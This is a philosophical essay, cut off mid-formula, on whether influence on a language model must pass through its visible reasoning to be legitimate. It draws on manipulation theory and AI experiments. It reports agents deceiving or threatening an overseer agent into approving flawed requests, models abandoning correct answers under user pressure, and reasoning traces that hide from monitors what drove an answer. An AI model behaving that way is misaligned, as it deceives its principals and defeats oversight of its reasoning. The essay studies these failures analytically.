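# Must Influence on a Language Model Pass Through Its Visible Reasoning to Be Legitimate?

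## The question and the terms it needs

Most writers distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, and people who call an influence manipulative are usually objecting to it. They often object because manipulation bypasses the target's reason, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers disagree about whether manipulation can be defined this way. People who build and test artificial intelligence have adopted the same idea. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which concerns the influence of AI systems on people, treats manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. Anthropic tells its Claude models never to influence people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency".

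In both documents a machine influences a person, but people can also influence a machine. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how texts continue. Such models now often read documents, exchange messages and place orders for a person or a firm, so other parties have reason to influence them. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), these parties include attackers who plant instructions in what a model reads, as well as advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers, who shape its behaviour through default settings, contracts or commercial incentives. Existing frameworks, according to the same paper, do not yet reliably separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation in such systems.

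One proposal for drawing the line starts from a peculiarity of recent models. Many of them write a long working text before they answer, and people can read it. This text is the chain of thought, or trace. The proposal is that an influence on a language model is legitimate only if it passes through the model's visible reasoning, because that reasoning is the faculty which manipulation bypasses. In steps:

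1. An influence that bypasses the target's capacity to reason is illegitimate.
2. A language model exercises its capacity to reason in its chain of thought, and nowhere else.
3. So an influence that does not pass through the chain of thought bypasses that capacity, and is illegitimate.

Much of the argument depends on the words "and nowhere else". If a model also reasoned outside the text, an influence could bypass the trace and still engage the model's reason. Anthropic comes close to step 2 when it asks that Claude's visible reasoning "reflect the true, underlying reasoning that drives its final behavior", but this is a wish about the model. Whether models meet it is an empirical question, and experiments have often found traces that omit what influenced the answer.

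### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe most current systems as still essentially token-prediction machines. They add that these systems' layered networks can hold higher-order patterns that work somewhat like categories.

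A reasoning model writes a trace first and then an answer. Models in the Qwen series, for example, put the trace between special tags, as *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) notes, so that software can tell the two apart. The same network produces both by the same procedure. Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for everything that comes later, so the trace can affect the answer. Given a prompt *q*, the model draws a trace *t* with probability P(*t* | *q*), and then draws an answer *a* with probability P(*a* | *q*, *t*). The model still has the prompt in its input when it writes the answer, so something in the prompt can alter the answer directly as well as by altering the trace.

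A language model produces text using two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. The weights are the network's stored settings, often billions of them, which are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025), developers usually train a model to predict the next token, then fine-tune it, or train it further, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make outputs that people prefer more likely. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. Each layer combines the previous layer's activations with its own weights to compute new ones. Activations change with every token, and only a small part of the information in them appears in the output text.

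That hidden part can include a decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to read from a model's activations whether the model was going to call a software tool. The probe succeeded with high confidence on activations from before the model began to write, in some cases before the first token of the trace. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so the team also changed the activations directly, a method called steering. In the simplest version, the experimenter replaces the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a vector associated with one decision and α sets the strength of the push.

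An outside party can thus influence a model in four places. It can change the prompt, which includes every document, message and search result the model reads. It can edit the trace, if it controls the software that feeds the text back to the model. It can add a vector to the activations, if it controls the machine the model runs on. Or it can change the weights through training. Some of this access is much easier to get than the rest. A salesman can email a model that acts as a purchasing agent, but he would need control of the server to add a vector to its activations.

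Whether anything in this process counts as reasoning is disputed, and the dispute bears directly on step 2. According to *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations these networks perform. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that a reasoning model may generate several candidate explanations and select the most frequent or most consistent one, but does not understand them as competing reasons or endorse one as its own conclusion. On this view, the longer text is just further statistical selection. *Against Coercion* (2026) disagrees. It sets a lower standard, weak reasons-responsiveness, which an agent can meet without always doing the best thing. It holds that current models arguably show some of this already, since they could hardly manage demanding conversations without tracking what their users want.

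The main question is whether a capacity to reason requires understanding, or only that a system's outputs depend in the right way on the reasons there are. If it requires understanding, and models have none, then a model has no capacity to reason that anyone could bypass, and the proposal loses its stated justification. A defender could still make the more modest claim that the trace is the part of the process people can inspect, and that the considerations that ought to decide the matter are supposed to be brought together there. How much that claim can support depends on what "legitimate" means.

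### One purchase, five influences

Chai and Railton imagine a person asking an agent to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, the agent checks showings and reviews, considers the person's tastes and buys the ticket. Suppose a firm uses a similar agent, built on a reasoning model, to buy machine parts. It must choose between suppliers A and B on price, quality and delivery, and left to itself it would usually choose A. Another agent's goal is to get it to choose B.

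- Case 1 is a test report. The other agent sends a sound report from an independent laboratory, which shows that B's parts last longer. The trace discusses the report, and the model chooses B.
- Case 2 is a note that the director likes B. The model chooses B, while its trace talks about price and delivery and never mentions the note.
- Case 3 is steering. The other agent has gained access to the running model and adds a vector to its activations that pushes it towards B.
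- Case 4 is a false argument. The other agent writes, fluently, that A's parts wear out sooner, but it has compared A's results under heavy load with B's under light load, and its conclusion is untrue. The trace goes through the argument and accepts it.
- Case 5 is fine-tuning. Before the firm installed the agent, somebody trained the underlying model further on examples that favour B. No message about B's merits reaches the agent on the day, but it now prefers B.

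In tests, one agent can already influence another in broadly this way. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent sought approval for a flawed request from an overseer agent, which checked the request against a reference document. Across three settings (data protection, computer code and research methods), deception raised the approval rate by 31 to 36 percentage points, persuasion by 18 to 19 and threats by 6 to 15. For deception and threats, the lower figure covers all runs in which the experimenters told the first agent to use the tactic, and the higher figure covers only those in which it attempted the tactic and otherwise followed its instructions. All the estimates may be somewhat too high, because an overseer under influence had several chances to approve, while a comparison run ended at the overseer's first decision. Even so, deception had the largest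 effect, so Case 4 is of practical as well as philosophical interest.

In Case 2, whether the director's preference should count depends on the firm's rules, which the example leaves open. The director may not be entitled to favour a supplier, or the firm may be content to let the director's preference settle a close call. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions it finds in shared documents as information, not as commands. A model that treated the note this way could properly give it some weight if the firm's rules allowed it.

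There is some evidence of what the trace would look like in Case 3. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models against their original decision about whether to use a tool, the behaviour flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often contained rationalisations of the new decision rather than resistance to it. So the steered purchasing agent might well produce a reasonable-looking paragraph in favour of B.

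Cases 3 and 5 also don't fit neatly into the ordinary notion of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes everyday tactics, such as guilt trips and nagging, from the "global" manipulation discussed in debates about free will, in which someone reprograms most or all of a person's mind, for instance by direct neurological engineering. Steering and fine-tuning resemble neurological engineering in method, but in the purchasing example they change one preference and leave the rest of the model mostly unchanged, which is closer in scale to a guilt trip.

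### Two senses of "legitimate"

Someone who calls the steering in Case 3 illegitimate might mean that it wrongs the model. That depends on the model's moral status, meaning whether it can be wronged. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that a system merits moral consideration if, on our evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it has moral interests in its own right. They count systematic deception among the wrongs developers could do to such a system, and they allow for wrongs without harms, as when someone takes an undue risk and nothing bad happens. Their argument concerns emulations of human brains and advanced successors of today's models, so it does not settle whether the purchasing agent merits moral consideration.

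The evidence on current systems is thin. Ward proposes three necessary conditions for personhood (agency, an ability to ascribe mental states to others, and self-awareness) and finds mixed evidence that language models meet them. He knew of no evaluation for self-reflection, the ability to step back from one's own aims and change them. This gap matters most here because the most natural account of how Case 3 could wrong a model depends on that capacity. Many people think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, and Ward notes that theories of autonomy give self-reflection a central role. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experience, but concede that very little is understood about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that errors in either direction are harmful. People may become dependent on a system or trust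 it too far if they wrongly see a mind in it, and they may do wrong on a large scale if they deny a mind that exists. As a precaution, Anthropic has included a welfare assessment in the documentation of its model Opus 4.

The other meaning of "illegitimate" is that the influence corrupts the decision for the people who rely on it. This meaning requires no view about the model's moral status. A shopkeeper who rests a thumb on the scales wrongs the customer, even though the scales have no interests. In Case 3, the firm wants a choice based on price, quality and delivery but receives one based on a vector. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that legal and seemingly routine design choices can also create conflicts of interest and hidden influence. A developer that fine-tuned its model to favour a business partner would be an example of Case 5.

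The same act can be illegitimate in one sense but not the other. If the firm itself steered the agent towards B, openly and for good commercial reasons, it would corrupt nobody's decision, but it might still wrong a model that had moral status. The proposal also needs different support in each sense. Showing that bypassing the trace wrongs the model requires something close to step 2 as it stands, that the model has a real capacity to reason of its own. The modest claim about an inspectable process may be enough to show that bypassing the trace corrupts the decision, provided that the trace is a good guide to how the model decides.

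### Necessary or sufficient

The proposal's "only if" means that passing through the trace is necessary for an influence to be legitimate. A legitimate influence that does not pass through the trace would therefore refute it. One candidate is a harmless variant of Case 5 in which the developer trained the model to care about durability, the firm is glad of it, and the model applies that preference without writing it down. Case 2 is another candidate if the firm's rules allow the director's preference to count. Case 3 as described is the sort of influence the proposal is meant to exclude.

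Sufficiency is the converse claim, that any influence which does pass through the trace is legitimate. The proposal does not assert this, but a supervisor who reads a trace, finds nothing hidden and signs the order relies on something like it. Case 4 is the difficult example for sufficiency, because the full false argument appears in the trace. A defender could reply that the firm at least had the chance to catch the mistake by reading it. The defender could also require that the model assess the argument competently, but the test would then concern how well the model handles an influence as well as the route the influence takes. Either claim could survive the failure of the other, so necessity could hold even if Case 4 refuted sufficiency. Case 1 satisfies both claims and cannot decide between them, but it is a useful check because a criterion that ruled out a sound test report would be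 too strict for any buyer to accept.

Neither claim can be tested until "passes through" is defined more precisely. In Case 2, the note might have worked by changing what the model wrote about price and delivery. Its influence would then have run entirely through the trace, even though the trace never mentions the director and a reader would naturally say that the note bypassed it.

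## What it means for manipulation to bypass reason

The proposal's first premise, that an influence is illegitimate if it bypasses the target's capacity to reason, comes from a philosophical discussion about people. Philosophers in that discussion have mostly asked whether all manipulation bypasses reason, which is a slightly different question. Cases where a person is manipulated while reasoning throughout would count against treating a clean reasoning trace as sufficient for legitimacy. The premise itself would be refuted by a harmless influence that bypasses reasoning. The literature has examples of both kinds, and how strongly they count against these claims depends on what "bypass" means.

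The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation illustrates what a definition has to cover with a hypothetical example. Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, but giving her reasons hasn't worked. He could now charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, warn her that her friends will disapprove, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People ordinarily call such tactics manipulation, though the details can matter. For example, if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, it may be fair to make her feel guilty about it.

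### Influence that never reaches deliberation

An influence literally bypasses reason when it produces behaviour without any input from the target's deliberation. The usual example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message urging viewers to drink Coke appears too briefly for them to notice, and they go and buy one. Similarly exaggerated versions of hypnosis and behavioural conditioning are other examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably none of these techniques works nearly so well in reality. If they did, they would be clear cases of manipulation. The philosopher Eric Cave adds appeals to unconscious motives, although he does not claim that all manipulation takes this form. The most extreme examples are thought experiments in which someone uses machinery to control a person's brain and directly decides what the person will choose.

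This reading is too strict to serve as a definition. Tonya still deliberates when Irving uses any of his tactics. If he exaggerates the advantages of his option, she weighs the exaggerated advantages, and if he threatens to sulk, she considers whether her plan is worth putting up with a week of sulking. A definition that covers only subliminal messages and devices that act on the brain omits nearly everything people complain about as manipulation.

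### Hidden influence

A looser reading is that manipulation bypasses *conscious* reasoning, because the target does not notice it. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version in 1981, in which the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Alan Strudler suggested in 2005 that it is enough for manipulation if a chain of events has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The most influential version comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 2019 defined manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of".

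Many kinds of influence fit this definition. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when a surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when the surgeon says that 10 per cent die, and few would suspect that the wording had influenced them. Misdirection and gaslighting also depend on going unnoticed. If autonomy depends on self-reflection, the definition also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect on an influence they don't notice.

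Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, though, are very hard to miss. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a woman called Janice who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father wants her to save her money, and he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. Janice may know what her father is doing and how it works on her, and still act on the guilt. Barnhill thinks manipulators favour secrecy because it makes success more likely, but that secrecy isn't what makes their influence manipulative.

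One way to save the account is to say that the manipulator hides an intention, even when the influence is obvious. Radim Belohrad defends a view like this, and Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods make the real intention deniable. Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning his ruin, fits both views. But when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, the parent knows what the teenager wants, and the nagging doesn't depend on the teenager being able to deny it.

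### Non-rational influence

Janice's guilt did enter her deliberation, so perhaps the problem is the kind of influence guilt is. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On this reading, manipulation bypasses *rational* deliberation by introducing something non-rational into it. This account fits guilt trips better than an account based on secrecy does, and it explains why people think of manipulation as the opposite of rational persuasion.

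It also rules out many harmless influences. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even if they tell the smoker nothing new. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine how an action would feel from the other side, and much of the persuasion comes from that imagined feeling. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer hardly any evidence about what she is usually like, and nobody objects. If all these influences bypass reason in Raz's sense, the proposal's first premise is false in that sense, because they are not illegitimate.

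A defender could answer that reason includes the emotions, so a well-judged appeal to fear or sympathy counts as rational. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would then need to know which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the question that the idea of bypassing was meant to answer. A second case from Barnhill shows that the emotion itself does little to settle whether an appeal is manipulative. Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father finds out and spends the weekend telling her that what she did was wrong and that she should return it. She feels very guilty and gives the money back. The father, the repetition and the guilt are all much as before, but this time Barnhill sees no manipulation. The obvious difference is that, unlike in the plane ticket case, the daughter has done something to feel guilty about.

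### The politician who quotes Scripture

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, challenges the idea that manipulation bypasses reason by discussing manipulation that needs the target to reason. He describes the rational capacities as those that enable people to assess and revise their beliefs by basic logic; to evaluate their options against their own beliefs, values and preferences; to adjust these in the light of new information; and to act on their judgement about what they have most reason to do. In his terms, an influence bypasses these capacities if it does not engage them at all.

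His main example is a politician called Jones, a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones regularly invokes Scripture when he argues for his platform, although he is very sceptical that God exists or that Scripture is true. His voters hear the references and infer that he is like them. Given their beliefs and values, that is a reason to vote for him, so they do. Jones relies on them to make this inference, and he would have no use for the quotations if he thought they could not recognise an apparent reason. He plausibly manipulates them, but he does not bypass their rational capacities. If the voters had written out their reasoning before they voted, it would have included the biblical references and a sensible inference from them.

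The natural reply is that Jones subverts his voters' reason rather than bypassing it. Gorin considers several meanings of "subvert". It might mean producing a state of mind in which the rational capacities cannot work properly, as when officials frighten the public before pushing through a bill that increases their own power. But a manipulator can also exploit an existing weakness. Suppose a doctor thinks an expensive treatment would be futile for his ninety-year-old patient, who insists on having it. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, but doesn't mention that 90 per cent do. She decides against the treatment. The doctor seems to have manipulated her, though he induced no panic or compulsion.

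Perhaps subverting the rational capacities means preventing them from serving their function, which is to help a person achieve her own ends. The doctor's patient wants to live as long as possible, and the doctor's wording leads her away from that. Gorin answers with the case of Jacques, who has concluded after long reflection that life would be meaningless without God and that he would then have no reason to go on. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Given his beliefs and values, Jacques has reasoned consistently. One could still object that his beliefs about meaning were mistaken, and that the function of the rational capacities is to guide people towards what they have good reason to do, whatever they happen to believe, in which case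 James did subvert them.

For this last version, Gorin needs an example of a manipulator who gives people good reasons, and he offers two. In the first, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows she cannot win on it. She adopts whatever policies the polls favour, argues for them persuasively, wins, and vigorously pursues an environmental programme that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also objectively the right ones. That is not quite enough, because the voters still lacked a fact about her that they would have counted heavily against her. The second example is stronger. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time, so he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments until you trust him. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. You had good reason to trust him throughout, and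 as things turned out you lost nothing by it. If he was still manipulating you, then it is possible to manipulate someone with sound arguments alone.

The general point seems right, though a reader might hesitate over that "if" because the plot came to nothing. As Gorin argues, manipulators choose reasons for their effect, and a good reason can be as effective as a bad one. In the purchasing example, the agent might send the sound laboratory report only to win the buyer's trust before sending a false one, and the buyer's trace would look the same whether or not the agent had that plan.

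Gorin also thinks that manipulation need not be wrong. He imagines a doctor who uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that fits her considered judgement but that her depression makes difficult. He calls this manipulation and thinks it is not even slightly wrong. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. A more common view is that there is a presumption against it, which circumstances can sometimes defeat or outweigh.

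### Tracking reasons, trickery and pressure

Even critics of the view that manipulation bypasses reason tend to agree that it is somehow hostile to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2018 Gorin was describing manipulation as influence that deliberately "fails to track reasons", which it can do without bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality. For example, the candidate Jones quotes Scripture because it wins votes, and would do so whether or not it gave voters a good reason to choose him. Jason Hanna holds that manipulators intentionally use non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse.

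Massimo Renzo's 2025 account is the most developed of these. On his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The manipulator does this by exploiting the capacity that lets people act for reasons. Jones is therefore a standard case on this account, because he needs the crowd to be able to draw inferences.

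For all three, it is difficult to specify which reasons count. A person has moral and prudential reasons, including some she recognizes and some she has failed to notice, and an influence may help her follow some while leading her away from others. This is easier to settle for an agent with a job. The purchasing agent can rely on the firm's reasons, so an influence that draws it away from those is wrong in a fairly definite sense.

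Another family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. Deception tricks someone into a false belief, and on this view manipulation can also trick her into a misplaced emotion, a misdirected concern or a bad reason. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. People should attend to what is true and relevant, desire what they believe they have most reason to pursue, and feel emotions that fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, whether or not the means are rational. As Barnhill explains, Noggle allows for what he calls non-rational counselling, in which a vivid description of starving children might bring a listener's feelings closer to what the facts warrant. His account also handles the case of Janice's two weekends well.

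Barnhill accepts most of this account but finds it too broad. An adviser who tells a president that a policy will get him re-elected may lead him to act too selfishly, which falls short of an ideal, without manipulating him. She therefore adds that the target must fall short in ways that are typically against the target's own interest, or probably so in the circumstances.

Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle in 1996, like Claudia Mills a year earlier, meant the influencer's own view of what is a good reason or a fitting state. Hanna argues for an objective standard. If the other agent in Case 4 believed its lopsided comparison was fair, the comparison would be an honest mistake on Noggle's 1996 account but could be manipulation under an objective standard. The buyer's trace would not show what the other agent believed.

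Trickery accounts don't easily cover nagging, charm and emotional blackmail, which can work without giving the target a faulty belief or feeling. Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation, or part of it, as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a physician makes clear to a patient that refusing a drug would upset the physician. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but takes it anyway to stay on good terms. Most philosophers who write about pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation among others. Joel Rudinow combined trickery and pressure in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

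Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure leaves it unclear why the two should count as the same thing. Noggle's more recent answer, from 2025, is that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, and pressure induces a choice against one's own better judgement. Whether pressure works that way remains open, since a patient who gives in to a doctor's pressure may sensibly value a good relationship with the doctor. Michael Klenk looks instead at the manipulator, whom he considers negligent for choosing a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen think that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover all the cases. Barnhill suggests in a later paper that, for many practical purposes, one can identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem, without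 settling the definition. This seems like good advice for steering and fine-tuning.

### Reasons that work outside deliberation

The cases of Jones, Jacques and the patient liar show that manipulation can engage the target's reasoning. Another line of argument holds that an influence can give the target a reason without involving conscious deliberation. Much of this argument concerns nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or incentives. For example, new staff save more when their employer enrols them in a pension plan at a higher default rate, because people tend to accept the default. Critics of nudging say that it bypasses reason and so threatens autonomy. Its defenders often concede that it bypasses reason but reply that this is inevitable, since a cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level.

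In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that nudges bypass reasoning. He defines a reason as a consideration for or against an action or belief. A reasoning mechanism is one whose proper function is to respond to reasons appropriately, by making a person more or less inclined to act, or more or less confident, according to the reason's actual strength. The person need not be conscious of this process. Levy argues that people take a default or a frame as an implicit recommendation, and that a recommendation is evidence, which it is rational to be guided by under many conditions. On this account, a mechanism that responds to defaults is performing the function of a reasoning mechanism.

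One of Levy's examples comes from a study of lung specialists by Aberegg, Haponik and Terry. When the researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54 per cent of the specialists said yes. When they said that a scan had already been ordered but not yet carried out, 71 per cent let it stand. Aberegg and his colleagues attributed the difference to a bias in favour of leaving things as they are, since they thought only the clinical facts should count. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is itself evidence about what the right decision is. The percentages fit either explanation. Distinguishing between them would require varying how reliable the earlier doctor's judgement was and seeing whether the specialists' answers changed with it.

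Levy makes a similar case about elections, where candidates at the top of the ballot paper have a small advantage. Officials usually list the names alphabetically or draw lots, so the candidates' order is unrelated to their quality. The philosopher John Doris sees such effects as a threat to human agency. On his test, a cause of a person's behaviour defeats her agency if she would not accept it as a reason were she aware of it. Levy thinks that a mechanism for picking up recommendations is misfiring here. The effect is strongest among voters with little information, who most need a recommendation. He also thinks that what people would say about the causes of their behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether those causes are reasons.

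In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy offers a broader criterion: a process belongs to reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. Elsewhere he accepts that nudges can undermine autonomy when they present bad reasons, such as a badly chosen default, and he is unsure whether priming gives people evidence or merely biases them. In *Nudges to reason*, a reply to a critic, Levy (2017) allows that even nudges designed to make people more receptive to evidence may threaten autonomy in some uses and circumstances. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) agrees that a nudged person can reason well, but sees this as a danger because a designer can count on people to guide themselves towards the designer's ends, much as Jones counts on his voters.

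Levy's argument also doesn't excuse whoever chooses the frame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. The doctor who quotes the death rate is in a similar position. On Levy's view, his patient may be responding sensibly to an implied recommendation, and the doctor does think that she should not have the treatment. But he conceals his reason, which is that she is unlikely to live long enough to benefit and somebody else could use the resources. He could therefore be manipulating her even if there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

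Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that people often act for good reasons without deliberating about them, and sometimes against the result of their deliberation. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. In Arpaly's reading, Huck acts because his time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a fellow human being, although he never puts this to himself as a reason and thinks of his action as a moral failure. She also describes a graduate student who firmly believes that she should finish her doctorate, but becomes restless and miserable and leaves on what looks to her like an impulse. The student's misery was a response to features of the programme that made it wrong for her.

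A sceptic could say that Huck is merely soft-hearted and does the right thing by luck. The reply has to be that Jim's humanity itself moves Huck, and that he would have acted differently without it. If that is right, conscious deliberation is only one way of responding to reasons. If somebody had arranged for Huck to spend time with Jim, hoping that Huck would come to see him as a person, this would have bypassed Huck's explicit moral reasoning, which had led him to conclude that he should turn Jim in. Yet it is hard to see what would have been illegitimate about it.

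### What each account requires of a target

Each of these accounts presupposes something about the target, and human beings have all of it. With a language model, one has to check.

| Manipulation as | What the target needs | What one would look for in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Influence that does not engage deliberation | A place where deliberation happens | Whether the influence entered that place |
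| Hidden influence | Awareness of what influences it | Whether the model registers the influence, or could easily do so |
| Non-rational influence | A difference between rational and non-rational ways of reaching decisions | Which kind of process produced the answer |
| Trickery | States, such as beliefs, that norms apply to | Whether those states are accurate and fitting |
| Pressure | Something to lose, or a weakness to press on | Whether the model gave way to a cost or to insistence |
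| Influence that undermines the response to reasons | A capacity to respond to reasons | Whether the answer depends on how good the reasons are |

A visible trace looks essential only if legitimate influence must pass through a place where the model deliberates, or if the model must be aware of the influence. If a model deliberates anywhere that people can point to, the trace is the obvious candidate, so an influence that bypasses the trace seems to bypass deliberation. The trace is also where a person would naturally look for a sign that the model had noticed something.

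Neither connection is automatic. The idea of a place for deliberation reintroduces the proposal's second premise, that the model reasons only in its trace. As for awareness, if a language model is aware of nothing, then every influence on it is hidden in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense, including the sound test report in Case 1. Their definition then cannot be used to separate good influences from bad. A defender of the proposal would have to replace awareness with something else, most naturally mention in the trace. But whether a mention indicates anything like noticing depends on how the model came to write it.

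Trickery depends on whether the model ends up with a faulty representation, wherever in the system that representation is. The false claim in Case 4 is just as faulty even though it is written in the trace. Pressure can also be entirely visible, as when the trace records that the other agent has asked for the ninth time and the model then gives in.

On accounts like Renzo's, the question is whether the model gave the director's note in Case 2 as much weight as the firm's rules allow, and no more. A trace might help to answer this. But a model that gave the note the right weight without mentioning it would still have responded to a reason, as Huck did. Discussing the note at length would not make the response adequate if the model then gave the note far too much weight.

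## Three things "passing through the reasoning" can mean

An influence can "pass through the reasoning" in three senses. Disclosure means the influence is mentioned in the trace. Mediation means the influence changes the answer by changing the text of the trace. Weighing means the model assesses the influence as a reason, and the result depends on how good a reason it is.

Anyone who can read the trace can check it for disclosure. Checking for mediation requires running the model again with a different trace to see whether the answer changes. Checking for weighing requires changing the influence itself, for example by sending a report from a less reliable laboratory, to see whether the model becomes less likely to choose B.

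### The five cases under each reading

| Case | Disclosure | Mediation | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound test report | Yes | Probably | Yes, if a weaker report would have counted for less |
| 2. Director's note | No | Possibly, through what the trace says about price and delivery | Possibly, if the note got the weight the firm's rules allow |
| 3. Steering | No | Possibly, if the vector changed the trace | No |
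| 4. False argument | Yes | Probably | Only if a worse argument would have had less effect |
| 5. Fine-tuning | No | Possibly, if the training changed the trace | No |

In Case 3 the vector gives the model nothing to weigh. A stronger vector pushes harder towards B however bad B's parts are. The vector can still change the trace, and the altered trace can then lead to B. In Case 5 the training changes how the model weighs price, quality and delivery, but the model never weighs the training itself. The same is true of the harmless variant, in which the developer trained the model to care about durability, and of whatever training taught the model to compare suppliers. So anyone who demands weighing must either limit the demand to considerations that reach the model in a particular decision or condemn all training.

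Small changes to Case 2 can produce each of the three alone. Disclosure occurs alone if the model mentions the note in its trace, concludes there that the note shouldn't count and settles on A, but then orders from B anyway. Mediation occurs alone if the note makes the model dwell on B's fast delivery in its trace, and would have done so whoever had sent it. For weighing alone, suppose A and B are tied and the firm lets the director's preference settle ties. The model writes the same trace it would have written without the note, then picks B because the director prefers it. It would have picked A if the note had come from a junior clerk.

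Experiments have found several of these combinations. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which a reasoning model under pressure from a user reached the correct answer in its trace and then gave a wrong one. In 84 per cent of them, the correct letter was still the most probable at the answer position just after the trace, but the model printed a different letter. The paper points to competition in the model's late layers between the trace's conclusion and the letter the user had pressed for. Whatever the mechanism, the pressure seems to have affected the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

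Mediation also occurs without disclosure. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. The models needed the trace to reach the answer, but the trace didn't reveal the property that a monitor was looking for. *State over Tokens* (Mosh Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) shows how this is possible with a simple program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs all the earlier numbers to compute the next. A variant could add ten to each number when writing it and subtract ten when reading it, so the trace would show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Every number would still matter to the result, but a reader who took them at face value would be wrong about all of them.

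A trace can mention an influence without assessing it. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) includes instructions for judging whether a trace acknowledges a hint about the answer. Under these instructions, "I'll go with (C) as it seems to be the expected answer" counts as an acknowledgement. So does a remark that the suggested answer was incorrect, even though the model has then rejected the hint. This rule is sensible for checking whether a trace reveals a hint, but in the (C) example the model defers to the hint without assessing it.

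Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separated mediation from weighing by planting errors in the trace. They took questions that the model Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. On school mathematics, where its normal accuracy was 86.5 per cent, the model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of continuations. On a set of hard reasoning problems, where its normal accuracy was 57.9 per cent, it did so in 40.9 per cent. The two sets had different kinds of planted error, but when Jia and Mu used the same kinds on general-knowledge questions and on the hard problems, each kind still misled the model more often on the hard problems, by 12 to 24 percentage points. A model that follows a planted error shows mediation without weighing, and this happened most often where the model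 was weakest.

In the remaining runs, the model either corrected the error in writing or continued as though it weren't there. The second case is hard to interpret because the model may have assessed the bad step and discarded it without saying so, or may not have been relying on the text at all.

### Measuring mediation

Mediation is the easiest of the three to define mathematically. Let *X* be the influence, *T* the trace and *A* the answer. The total effect of the influence is

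P(*A* = B with *X*) − P(*A* = B without *X*).

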